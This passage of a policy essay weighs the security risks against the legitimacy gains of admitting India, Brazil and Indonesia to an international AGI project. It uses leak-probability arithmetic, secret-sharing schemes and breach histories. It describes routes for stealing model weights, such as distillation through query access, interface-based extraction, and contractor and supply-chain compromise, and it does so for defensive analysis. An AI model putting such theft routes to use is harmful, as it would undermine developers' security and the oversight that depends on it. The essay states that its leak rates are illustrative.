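No government is known to have published ratings of individual laboratories, so estimates come from researchers and the companies themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models that companies use internally, rates leading companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups but not a determined state. The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system prematurely revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, became public by mistake. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access. None of these reports involved stolen weights.

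A single rating hides differences between individual controls. Anthropic had already adopted some controls that RAND places at SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. It also limits outgoing data in the network, but SL4 requires the limit to be in the hardware.

The companies' own plans show that they only recently began preparing for the strongest attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic activated protections called ASL-3, meant partly to keep weights from thieves. Its policy then covered criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that attack widely without singling out a target, but not a state that used new methods to attack Anthropic specifically. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now treats the world's best-resourced attackers as a possible future threat and sets a target date of 1 July 2027 for a company-wide hardening effort. Anthropic's latest policy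 also names SL4 in its recommendation to the whole industry, according to thezvi's blog commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

SL5 is still a plan. Some of the RAND researchers argue in a proposal for IFP, an American policy institute, that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. They want the US government to build and own SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard, wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Both groups are campaigning for SL5 and have some reason to stress the present gap. But the task force thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for contributions, and no laboratory appears to have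 claimed to reach SL5.

Supporters of admission can argue from this gap that if Chinese hackers could already steal weights from an American laboratory with enough effort, keeping India out would protect those weights less than it seems. This holds for a project that stayed at SL3, but governments would presumably build the project to be more secure. As security at the American sites improved, hackers would have more reason to look for the same material in another member's ministry or laboratory. A poorly defended member would therefore do the most damage in a project that was otherwise well defended. This is an inference, and no published author makes the point about candidate states.

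No candidate state has a laboratory known to operate above SL3 either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies, and weight security is one of the elements they share. The twelve include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the UAE, but no company from India, Brazil or Indonesia. This suggests that, of the candidates considered here, only the UAE has a company that has publicly committed to protecting frontier weights, though the absence of Indian companies doesn't prove that they are careless.

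### What national rankings measure

India, Brazil and Indonesia all do very well in the best-known ranking of national cyber security. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. It scores countries out of 20 on each of five subjects:

- laws on cybercrime and data protection
- technical bodies, such as national teams that respond to attacks
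- national strategies and responsible agencies
- training and public awareness
- cooperation with other countries and with companies

In the 2024 edition, all three candidates reached the top tier, which requires at least 95 points out of 100. India scored 98.49. The top tier included the UAE, Bangladesh, Ghana and Rwanda, but not Canada, New Zealand or China. The tiers are probably a poor guide to how hard a country's networks are to break into, since few security officials would conclude that Ghana's are harder to break into than Canada's.

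The results look odd because the ITU measures commitments. A country earns points for passing a data protection law or setting up an incident response team, even if the team is ineffective. Governments supply much of the evidence themselves, though the ITU checks it. The index is useful for identifying countries that have no law or agency at all, but it doesn't test whether an agency would notice a patient intruder working for a foreign state.

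In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, tried to judge cyber capability directly by assessing 15 countries on seven subjects, including resilience, cyber intelligence and offensive operations. It sorted them into three tiers, with only the US in the first. The second tier included Britain, Canada, Australia, China and Russia. The third included India and Indonesia, but also Japan, one of MacAskill's proposed founders. The IISS found that India's cyber intelligence focused mainly on Pakistan, much as its known spy cases do.

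The 2021 study didn't cover Brazil. The Cyber Defense Index, which MIT Technology Review Insights published for 2022–23, ranks 20 large economies, including all three candidates, and relies partly on a survey of executives. India came 17th, Brazil 18th and Indonesia last. The eight proposed founders in the index all ranked higher. Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea took the first three places, and Germany came 13th, just behind China.

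Neither ranking tests what would happen in an attack. The IISS counted a country's ability to attack others, and executives may not know how secure their companies are. But both rankings, unlike the ITU's index, place the candidates below most of the founders, which is a reason to expect weaker defences in an average Indian or Indonesian office. The project would depend on a few offices, though, such as the ministry that received its board papers, and a government could protect those much better than the average.

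### Breaches in the candidate states and their allies

On 20 June 2024, ransomware encrypted files at a temporary national data centre in Surabaya, Indonesia. The attack disrupted 282 government bodies, and failed immigration systems caused long queues at airports. The attackers demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay. Officials then admitted that only about 2% of the centre's data had been copied to the backup site. The attackers released the decryption key for free in early July.

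South Korea, a proposed founder, has also failed to back up government data. In September 2025 a fire unrelated to hacking destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files at a government data centre, and the files had no backup. But backups protect against loss, and theft would be a greater concern for the project. The more worrying part of the Indonesian case is that so many government bodies depended on one centre that criminals could break into.

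On 30 June 2025 thieves used a supplier's access to steal money from reserve accounts at Brazil's central bank. The supplier, C&M Software, connects smaller banks and payment companies to the central bank's systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment network, and the accounts belonged to its clients. One client, BMP, lost R$541 million, and estimates of the total ranged from about R$800 million to R$1 billion ($150 million to $185 million). Police arrested a C&M employee who, they said, had sold his login for R$15,000 (less than $3,000). The central bank said the thieves hadn't broken into its own systems. Even a careful ministry could lose a project's research the same way if it hired a careless contractor, and Anthropic's trouble with a contractor suggests that this risk isn't confined to Brazil.

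India's best-documented recent case is an attack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi, one of the country's leading public hospitals. In November 2022 ransomware encrypted about 1.3 terabytes of data on five of its servers, and staff used paper records for around two weeks. The government told parliament that the attackers had exploited poor separation between parts of the network. India did better at the Kudankulam nuclear plant in 2019. The plant first denied an attack, but its operator then confirmed malware on one computer in the administrative network and said the reactor controls were on a separate network and unaffected. This suggests India can isolate a system that it considers important enough, although the only account of the separation working comes from the operator.

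In May 2023, hackers linked to China broke into American government email using a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof of identity for the company's email service. They reached mailboxes at 22 organisations, including that of the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department, which noticed after about a month. In 2024 a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, but it couldn't establish how the hackers had obtained the key. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, took more than three years to notice intruders in its network. By the time it found them in April 2025, they had reached SIM data for almost 27 million users.

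The American case involved stronger attackers than the candidates' cases. State hackers breached Microsoft, while criminals after money carried out the Indonesian and Brazilian attacks and probably the Indian one. An SL3 system should stop such criminals. Criminals also break into American hospitals and companies, so the comparison partly reflects which cases became famous. But a government might well store confidential papers in a national data centre, so the Surabaya attack counts against Indonesia more than a breach at a private company would.

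Admitting a member with weaker security would mainly increase the number of groups that could steal weights or research. China might need one of its few top-priority operations to break into a well-built American site, but it could probably get into an ordinary ministry with one of its hundred or more standard operations. Iran or a criminal gang might also get into the ministry, and a gang could sell what it found. This is an inference from RAND's definitions.

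AI is likely to widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended members. Meserole (2026), who heads an industry body representing the large AI developers, told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from finding targets to extracting data. He expects the greatest harm to organisations with thin defences, which skilled attackers used to think weren't worth the effort. The time between the discovery of a software flaw and a working attack on it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. A ministry that takes weeks to install patches would be exposed for most of that time. AI also helps defenders find flaws first, so a candidate that received the project's models early might close some of the gap.

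### Weights can stay in a few places

Admitting new members need not add any sites that hold model weights, since MacAskill proposes keeping the weights in the founding countries. If Brazil joined on those terms, hackers who broke into its government's networks might still find passwords for using the models, so the project would have to limit what a member's account could do.

Dividing the encrypted weights among founders protects the stored copy, because a thief would have to steal from several governments. It does less to protect a model in use, since the chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that decrypt the weights only inside the processor, where the rest of the computer can't read them. They write that current commercial chips fall short of SL5 requirements and aren't designed to resist physical attack. An attacker would therefore target the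 buildings where the model runs, so the number of those buildings matters more than the number of members.

The draft SL5 standard would put each "weight enclave", the isolated systems with direct access to the weights, in one building. Transfers above the enclave's limit on outgoing data would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, and they don't yet know whether long-distance links can be secured against states. MacAskill's plan to spread computing among the founders could run into this problem before any candidate joined. The project would have to choose between training at one site, which would give the host country more control, and accepting connections that a state might break into.

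A candidate could increase the risk by asking for its own copy of the model. Governments often want to run sensitive systems on their own soil, and India might argue that it couldn't rely on a model that Washington could switch off. RAND's researchers treat a model that another organisation runs on its own premises as a separate environment to protect. They also warn that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations at home. Guards and encryption are of limited use against a host government that can order the police into the building. The same concern applies to the US, which would have half the computing.

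A thief can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Meserole warns that this process, called distillation, can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. A member government with generous access could easily hide distillation, and so could a hacker using that government's account. But MacAskill would also give cheap, restricted access to non-members in good standing, so refusing India membership would do little to prevent distillation. Limiting the number of questions and having staff watch for unusual patterns would help whether or not India joined.

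### Research secrets can't

Research secrets are harder to confine than model weights. If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte per second, a thief would need 23 days to remove the weights but only two seconds to remove a two-megabyte research report. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to research secrets and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Experts consulted for the paper rated human weaknesses, such as careless conversation, as easy to exploit even for attackers with few resources.

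Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. On that trend, a country that stole two years of such improvements could train a model of the same quality with about an eighth of the computing power. This would be especially useful to China, because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. The estimate assumes that the country couldn't have found the methods independently, and some would have leaked or appeared in scientific papers anyway.

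Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the research into parts and letting each person see only what they need. At the fourth of their five levels, people working on the research accept strict travel policies, report their relationships and work only from approved places. The fifth level adds government-style clearances, a ban on remote work and possibly on-site living quarters. No one at that level may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The experts who wanted strong measures accepted that these would greatly reduce productivity, and the sceptics mostly doubted that the benefit justified the loss.

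These rules would be especially awkward for a project with many members. A government that had paid for part of the project would expect reports, its board member would want to consult advisers at home, and its scientists would want to work on more than one problem. Each report sent to a capital would put research on another set of computers, over which the project's security staff would have less control. Both candidates and founders would add such computers, even if the candidates held no weights.

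Someone would have to check that the rules were working. For private companies, RAND has outlined several ways to enforce security standards, including a government programme that authorises developers and an industry body that certifies them. A joint project could similarly withhold sensitive material from a member until inspectors had tested the rooms and networks that would receive it. India might object to American inspectors in its ministries, and its case would be stronger if Germany didn't have to accept them. The inspections would also be more informative than any national ranking, because they would test the few computers that would hold the sensitive material.

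A well-run central site could make staff from a candidate country less exposed to hackers than some staff from founding countries. An Indian engineer who worked for two years in a closed compartment, with no personal devices or remote access, would give hackers fewer openings than a German colleague who read the same research on a laptop in Munich. Thiergart and colleagues propose restrictions that would continue after employment. But once the engineer went home to Bengaluru, the project could no longer control the computers she used, and she might write down what she remembered for a new employer with much weaker defences.

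## How much an added member raises the chance of a leak

Nobody can measure how much admitting India would raise the chance of a leak, because known spy cases and breaches don't translate into leak rates. Nobody has published an estimate for a joint AGI project either. The leak probabilities below are all invented for illustration, but arithmetic with them can still show which features of a new member matter most. The argument built on them is an inference.

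### When every member knows the whole secret

Suppose all the members know a training method in full. Let p_i be the chance that member i leaks it over a fixed period, say the project's first five years. Member i then keeps the secret with probability 1 − p_i. If a leak in one country makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that everyone keeps the secret is the product of these terms. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

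P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If each of MacAskill's nine founding members independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 16.6%. The table shows the effect of adding three members, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, under different assumptions.

| Members | Chance of at least one leak | Added by the newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine founders at 2% each | 16.6% | – |
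| Founders plus three newcomers at 10%, full access | 39.2% | 22.6 points |
| Founders plus three newcomers at 2%, full access | 21.5% | 4.9 points |
| Founders plus three newcomers at 0.5%, use of the model only | 17.9% | 1.2 points |

A new member's level of access affects the risk more than which country it is. Three newcomers as careful as the founders, but with full access, would add about four times as much risk as three that could only use the finished model. A single new member with security as good as Japan's would add 1.7 points with full access, more than India, Brazil and Indonesia would add together if they could only use the model.

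The risk is 0.5% rather than zero because a hacker could use an account with the model as a starting point. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of AI services, lists attacks that steal weights through a model's ordinary interface, although the best-known demonstration recovered only the last layer. Some of this risk would exist even if the three were not admitted, because MacAskill would also sell restricted access to non-members in good standing. If a non-member's account carried a 0.3% risk and a member's 0.5%, admitting the three would add only about 0.6 percentage points.

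The number of people with access may explain much of a country's figure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes restricting access the first line of defence for model weights, because a large model involves so many teams that many people end up with access. If each person with access had a one in a thousand chance of leaking, regardless of nationality, a government with five such people would have a 0.5% chance of a leak, one with 20 would have a 2% chance, and one with 105 would have a 10% chance. These are the three rates in the table, and here they result entirely from headcount. A new member could therefore be safer than a founder if it sent fewer people.

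The risk a new member adds also depends on the founders' own leak rate. A member with leak chance p raises the total by p × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a leak without it. The founders' 2% rate may be too low for a young project, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. If the founders were at 10% each, they would have a 61.3% chance of a leak by themselves, and three newcomers at 10% with full access would add only 10.5 points. If the founders were at 0.1% each, the same newcomers would add 26.9 points. Weak members add less risk to a leaky project only because it would probably lose the secret without them.

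### When governments hold parts of the weights

The formula above suits research secrets, which each informed person knows in full. Stored weights are different because the project can divide them so that no single government has anything usable. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting the weights, giving each founder a part, and allowing decryption only if two-thirds of the founders agree. A footnote suggests "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method". MacAskill's purpose is to stop the US from seizing the model, but the scheme also protects against thieves.

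*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses a curve instead. If two people must cooperate, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the secret, but one point leaves every possible height equally likely. If six people must cooperate, the line becomes a curve of degree five, which takes six points to determine.

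Each part can be as large as the original secret, so the project would probably encrypt the weights once and divide only the short key. The holders could also replace their parts regularly without changing the key, by choosing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same height. A thief who stole three parts this year and three next year could not combine them to recover the key, because the old and new parts would come from different curves.

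Suppose each of nine founders has a 2% chance of losing its part, and six parts open the weights. The chance that a thief gets at least six is:

Σ C(9, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 9

This comes to about 5 in a billion. If three newcomers, each with a 10% chance of losing its part, join under the same two-thirds rule, eight of the twelve parts are needed. The chance then falls to about 5 in ten billion, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure, even though each newcomer is five times as likely as an existing holder to lose its part.

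Widening the group lowers the figure because a thief would then need eight parts instead of six. The three newcomers are easier targets, but this doesn't make up for the two extra thefts, because most of the eight would still have to be from founders. If the project added the newcomers but still required only six parts, the chance would rise to about 1.2 in a million, more than 200 times the original figure. On MacAskill's terms neither change would happen, because only founders would hold parts.

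These tiny numbers are misleading because they are correct only if the holders fail independently. Governments buy much of the same software and hardware. Zhou and colleagues treat the supply chain as a separate route for attackers, since AI providers get datasets, stored models and the code that loads them from outside suppliers. Five of the nine founders exchange intelligence, and Delisle, the Canadian naval officer, sold Russia American and British secrets from a shared network. If there were even a one in a thousand chance that a single flaw opened all nine stores, the chance of theft would be about 0.1%, some 200,000 times the figure for independent failures. Newcomers with different software wouldn't help, because a thief would need only eight parts and the founders would hold nine.

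Correlation between members' leaks makes a leak of a research secret less likely and a leak of divided weights more likely. If the nine founders always leaked together or not at all, the chance that a research secret leaked would fall from 16.6% to 2%, while the chance that divided weights leaked would rise from almost nothing to 2%. Dividing the weights therefore helps most when the holders have as little in common as possible, including their suppliers and security staff.

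The figures also leave out the risk of a leak while the model is running, when its weights normally have to be whole and decrypted. In Shamir's example, company executives sign a cheque by feeding their parts of the signing key into a machine, which rebuilds the key, uses it and then destroys it. A model that answers questions all day would normally keep its weights assembled the whole time.

Cryptographers can compute on divided data without reassembling it, but doing so is very slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that one such method takes about five minutes to produce one token, a word or piece of a word, with a model of seven billion parameters. A 100-word paragraph would take about eleven hours, and frontier models are far larger. The same paper reports a slowdown of less than 7% from chips that decrypt data only inside the processor. That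 is fast enough to be practical, but a single machine then holds everything needed to run the model, so a thief could steal the model by defeating that machine's security.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible way to make a shared model harder to steal. Each participant runs only a few consecutive layers of the model and passes the results on. Software regularly scrambles neighbouring layers in ways that cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same but layers stolen at different times don't fit together. Scrambling every 30 seconds added 3% to the delay in answering. An attacker who tried to repair mismatched layers by further training needed at least 60% as much text as training from scratch would take.

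So no one strictly has to hold the whole model. But Long and colleagues tested the method only on models of roughly half a billion and one billion parameters, and they assume an attacker controls a small share of the machines. The US would host half the computing in MacAskill's design, so the method would give weak protection against the US or a hacker with wide access to the American half.

Until something like this works at full size, the number of running copies matters much more than the number of stored parts. If the model ran at two sites with a 2% chance of theft each, the chance of theft from at least one would be about 4%, or nearly eight million times the figure for divided storage. Adding a third site in a new member, with a 10% chance of theft, would raise the total to 13.6%. Some members would want such a site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*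 (2025), which proposes a US-led allied project, says that participating states may ask for the trained weights and that running the model in several countries could be faster and more efficient. The project would have to refuse such requests, or judge each site on its own security, for the divided-storage figure to be meaningful.

### Attackers with a choice of targets

The formula for whole secrets also leaves out how attackers behave, because it treats each member's chance of a leak as fixed. An attacker with limited staff would look for the easiest way in, so a Chinese intelligence service might put less effort into Canada after Indonesia joined.

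Suppose a rival can mount nine serious campaigns, each with a 2% chance of success against a founder and 10% against a newcomer with full access. Before admission, the rival has a 16.6% chance of at least one success. After admission, it could aim all nine campaigns at newcomers and raise that chance to 61.3%, compared with 39.2% from the simple formula. The 61.3% is probably too high, because a ministry that has defeated one attack may defeat the next in the same way. If a ministry that resisted once always resisted again, the rival would do best to try each of the three newcomers once and aim the other six campaigns at founders, which gives 35.4%. The true figure probably lies between 35.4% and 61.3%.

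Newcomers that could only use the model, at 0.5%, would be less attractive targets than the founders, so a rival that could choose freely would ignore them. Admitting them would then add nothing to the risk, unless a new member's network offered a way into a founder's, for example through shared accounts or a common document system. The simple formula therefore probably understates the gap between full access and use of the model only.

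The added risk also depends on what the rival already has. If China has a source in a German laboratory who knows a training method, a second source in India who knows the same method tells it little. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival already has everything the newcomers would learn. Three newcomers, each with a 10% chance of leaking, then add 13.6 percentage points to its chance of getting the secret, compared with 27.1 if it certainly had nothing. A critic who thinks Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the American AI companies therefore has less reason to worry about admitting Brazil.

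That argument has limits. A second source lets a rival check the first and keeps information coming if police arrest the first. The Soviet Union, for example, could compare Fuchs's and Hall's reports on the plutonium bomb. The argument also applies only to a rival that already has a source inside the project. A leak through a new member might be the first that Russia, Iran or a criminal group receives, even if China has had the material for a year.

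### How fast a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is most useful to a thief who can't yet build anything as good, so it becomes less useful to rivals as they catch up. There is no direct measure of how quickly they are catching up. The nearest substitute is the lag between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, so the lag gives a rough idea of how long China would need to reach the same level without theft.

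Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better, using an index that combines results from many tests. Under a stricter standard, which required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag was six months. Epoch says its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

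Most other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though faults at the companies hosting open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. For cyber capabilities, which a state would especially want, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

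In a simple model, the value of stolen weights falls linearly to zero over the lag. A thief who gets a model two months after the project finishes it has half the original advantage if the lag is four months, and 71% if it is seven. A copy stolen after a year would be worth almost nothing, because the thief's own engineers would have a better model by then.

The project's secrets would probably last longer than four months, because that figure comes from a market in which many companies compete, publish some of their methods and sell access to their models. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, with members banning large training runs elsewhere, which would leave outside rivals less to learn from. He also thinks that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, being able to pause even for a few months at a time could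 be "hugely valuable". A theft that set the project back four months at that point could do far more damage than one that set a company back four months today. The straight-line discount is therefore less reliable for the last few models before AGI than for ordinary ones.

### The break-even test

The project should admit a new member when:

G > ΔP × L

G is the gain in legitimacy, ΔP is the increase in the chance of a leak, and L is the loss if a fresh secret leaks. G and L have to be in the same units, such as percentage points of the chance that the arrival of AGI goes well. If a leak would cut that chance by 20 points, admitting three newcomers with full access, each with a 10% chance of leaking, would lower it by 0.226 × 20, or about 4.5 points. The gain in legitimacy would have to raise it by more than that. If the newcomers could only use the model, the reduction would be about a quarter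 of a point.

Dividing both sides by L gives the gain the project needs as a share of the loss. The next table starts with three newcomers at 10% with full access and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Founders at 2%, three newcomers at 10%, full access | 22.6% |
| Attackers aim all nine campaigns at the newcomers | 44.6% |
| Even chance that the rival already has the secret | 13.6% |
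| Theft comes halfway through the project's lead | 11.3% |
| Founders are at 10% too | 10.5% |
| Newcomers are as secure as founders (2%) | 4.9% |
| Newcomers can only use the model (0.5%) | 1.2% |

Limiting the newcomers' access has the largest effect, cutting the gain needed by a factor of about 18. Making them as secure as the founders cuts it by a factor of between four and five, and every other change alters it by a factor of about two. The comparison is somewhat biased against the other inputs because their ranges are also guesses, but limiting access would still have the largest effect if the figure for use of the model were 1% instead of 0.5%. A government can also decide quickly what access to give, whereas improving a country's vetting takes years.

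The loss from a leak, L, is far less certain than anything in the table. It could be close to the cost of a training run, or as large as a war that the project's members lose because a rival copied their best system. Someone who puts L a hundred times higher than someone else will need a hundred times the legitimacy gain, and no estimate of leak rates will settle that disagreement. But L would be the same whichever terms the newcomers joined on, so it cancels out when the project compares terms. Suppose each newcomer would have a 10% chance of leaking with full access and 0.5% if it could only use the model. If the narrower terms brought even a tenth of the legitimacy of full access, they would pass the test whenever full access did. For newcomers as secure as the founders, the narrower terms would have to bring a little over a quarter.

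## What legitimacy the project gains by admitting them

The break-even test needs a value for G, the gain in legitimacy, and nobody has measured it. People also use "legitimacy" in different senses. Forethought rates an international project as more legitimate than one run by the US alone and less legitimate than one run by the UN, but it doesn't define the term or say how large the differences are.

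### Rightful authority, acceptance and results

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, meaning the right to make rules and attach penalties and rewards to them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right.

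Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who studied the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy. A decision can be legitimate because the people it affects had a say in it (input legitimacy) or because it serves them well (output legitimacy). MacAskill's terms for non-members in good standing aim at output legitimacy, since they include a share of the equity and cheap use of the models. Membership would add input legitimacy by giving these countries a say in the project's decisions.

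Buchanan and Keohane think worldwide democracy is out of reach for now and don't require it. They ask that an institution have the continuing consent of democratic states, show basic respect for human rights, bring more benefit than the feasible alternatives, and act in line with its stated aims. They also want outsiders to have enough information to judge whether it meets these standards. A project that had to keep its research secret would struggle most with this last requirement.

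If Indian and Brazilian officials sat on the board, they could tell their own publics whether the project was keeping its promises, without knowing how the models worked. A promise not to use AI against Brazil's sovereignty is hard to believe if only the US and its allies can check it. The ability to check may be the most valuable thing a seat would add to the benefits that non-members already receive, though this is an inference, as Buchanan and Keohane weren't writing about AI.

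### How many people the members would represent

The table uses mid-2025 population estimates from the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*. For comparison, it includes the 37 named signatories of WAICO, China's AI organisation.

| Group | Population | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Nine founders | 766 million | 9% |
| India | 1,464 million | 18% |
| Indonesia | 286 million | 3% |
| Brazil | 213 million | 3% |
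| Founders and all three | 2,729 million | 33% |
| WAICO's 37 named signatories | About 3.3 billion | 40% |

India accounts for three-quarters of the population gain. Admitting India alone would raise the members' share of world population to 27%, while admitting only Brazil and Indonesia would raise it to 15%. The population argument for expansion is therefore mostly an argument for admitting India.

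Members wouldn't vote by population, however. If India bought 1% of the equity, one American would have as much voting weight as about 220 Indians. Even if India bought 15%, the ratio would be about 15 to one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) opposes both one vote per person and one vote per country. With one vote per person, a state might take control after AGI by quickly multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. With one vote per country, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the US.

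The same note argues that admitting more people matters less than it seems. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion gains only one more. On that scale, India, Brazil and Indonesia would add a little over half an order of magnitude. The scale suits Forethought's aim of having diverse moral views influence the long-term future. It is much less useful for judging whether people would accept the project, because an Indonesian gets no more say over the project when it already represents 766 million other people.

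A country's population also doesn't show how well its government represents anyone. Forethought wants a coalition of democracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classes Brazil as free but India and Indonesia as only partly free.

### Whether large states would keep the rules

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members need approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), and they must accept oversight to verify that the resulting model can't meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that want to stay in good standing must also get permission for these runs.

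At first the ban would barely affect Indian developers. In 2025 India's public AI programme offered them about 38,000 processors. Even if all of these processors had been Nvidia H100s, a training run at the limit would have occupied them for roughly two years. India's consent matters more because foreign companies could try to evade the ban there. To do so, a company would need a host country with large data centres and a government that didn't enforce the ban. India is already attracting large data centres, such as the $15 billion AI centre that Google announced for Visakhapatnam in October 2025.

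In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which the British research organisation GovAI published shortly before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Adan makes a general argument for seeking such consent early. She expects AI capabilities to spread as development becomes cheaper, so rules agreed by a few rich states will eventually need many more states to enforce them. A single lax country could undo some rules, for instance by failing to stop the publication of software that helps design biological weapons. States that take part from the start are more likely to stay committed, and they can object before the founders fix terms that others would reject. She adds that these countries have relevant expertise, including in preparing the data that AI companies train on, and that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it.

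Adan accepts that small groups agree faster and that their rules can spread. Her example is the global minimum tax, which began among the rich countries of the OECD and the G20 and is now supported by more than 130 countries. She also cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement as failures of exclusion, but these support her argument less well. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 by 478 votes to 39. Mistrust among the excluded countries may have contributed, but opposition within rich countries did most to stop both.

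India's nuclear history is better evidence. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and required all others to go without them. India called this discriminatory, refused to sign and tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008 the US persuaded the main nuclear suppliers to sell to India anyway, and India opened more of its civilian reactors to international inspectors. Between 2016 and 2018 India joined three groups that control exports of missile, military and chemical technology, after bringing its export lists into line with the groups' lists.

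So India does accept rules that come with something it wants. But it accepted the inspections in return for nuclear trade, without a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China still keeps it from joining. That suggests that benefits alone could secure much of the compliance the project needs. The sanctions on Russia are another reason not to expect too much from a seat. India, Brazil and Indonesia had no part in designing the sanctions and stayed out of them, but so did Turkey, which has a seat in NATO.

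### The youth advocates' case

*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, is a second published case. It comes from Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, and appeared ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Its signatories are advocates in India, Ghana, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Uzbekistan and Kenya who don't speak for their governments. None is from Brazil or Indonesia.

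Podar and colleagues give six reasons to include the Global South. Companies can move risky work to countries with weak rules, as rich countries once shipped toxic waste to poorer ones. Failures cross borders, as when milk contaminated in China in 2008 led 24 countries to impose bans. People may dismiss rules written without the Global South as neo-colonial. Poorer countries have experience that others lack, such as Kenya's with the benefits and frauds of mobile banking. Shared standards help everyone, as they do in aviation. And it is unfair to make decisions for 88% of humanity without consulting them.

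Most of this concerns safety rules, and the milk example would count against admission if it were applied to secrets. Podar and colleagues compare weak regulation to a leaky bucket, in which one hole is enough. Adding a country to a set of safety rules closes a hole, but giving it the project's research may open one. Their recommendations, such as AI safety institutes and joint safety tests, don't require access to a frontier laboratory's research.

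Their example on legitimacy is the UN's Global Compact for Migration, which they say struggled for lack of broad support. Most of the open opposition came from richer countries. The General Assembly endorsed the compact in December 2018 by 152 votes to five, with the US, Hungary, Israel, Poland and the Czech Republic voting against. An AGI project that admitted BRICS and SCO members could likewise gain acceptance in Delhi but lose it in Washington, where members of Congress might object to foreign governments voting on a technology that American companies had built. G has to include both effects.

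### Whether membership would reduce theft

Admitting these countries could lower the chance of a leak as well as raise it. Forethought expects outsiders who fear that the first AGI project will become a world government to consider stealing its weights, cutting corners on safety or even attacking its data centres. It therefore proposes giving non-members large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty. The argument is sound, but it only supports giving outsiders benefits and reassurance, which MacAskill would do without making them members.

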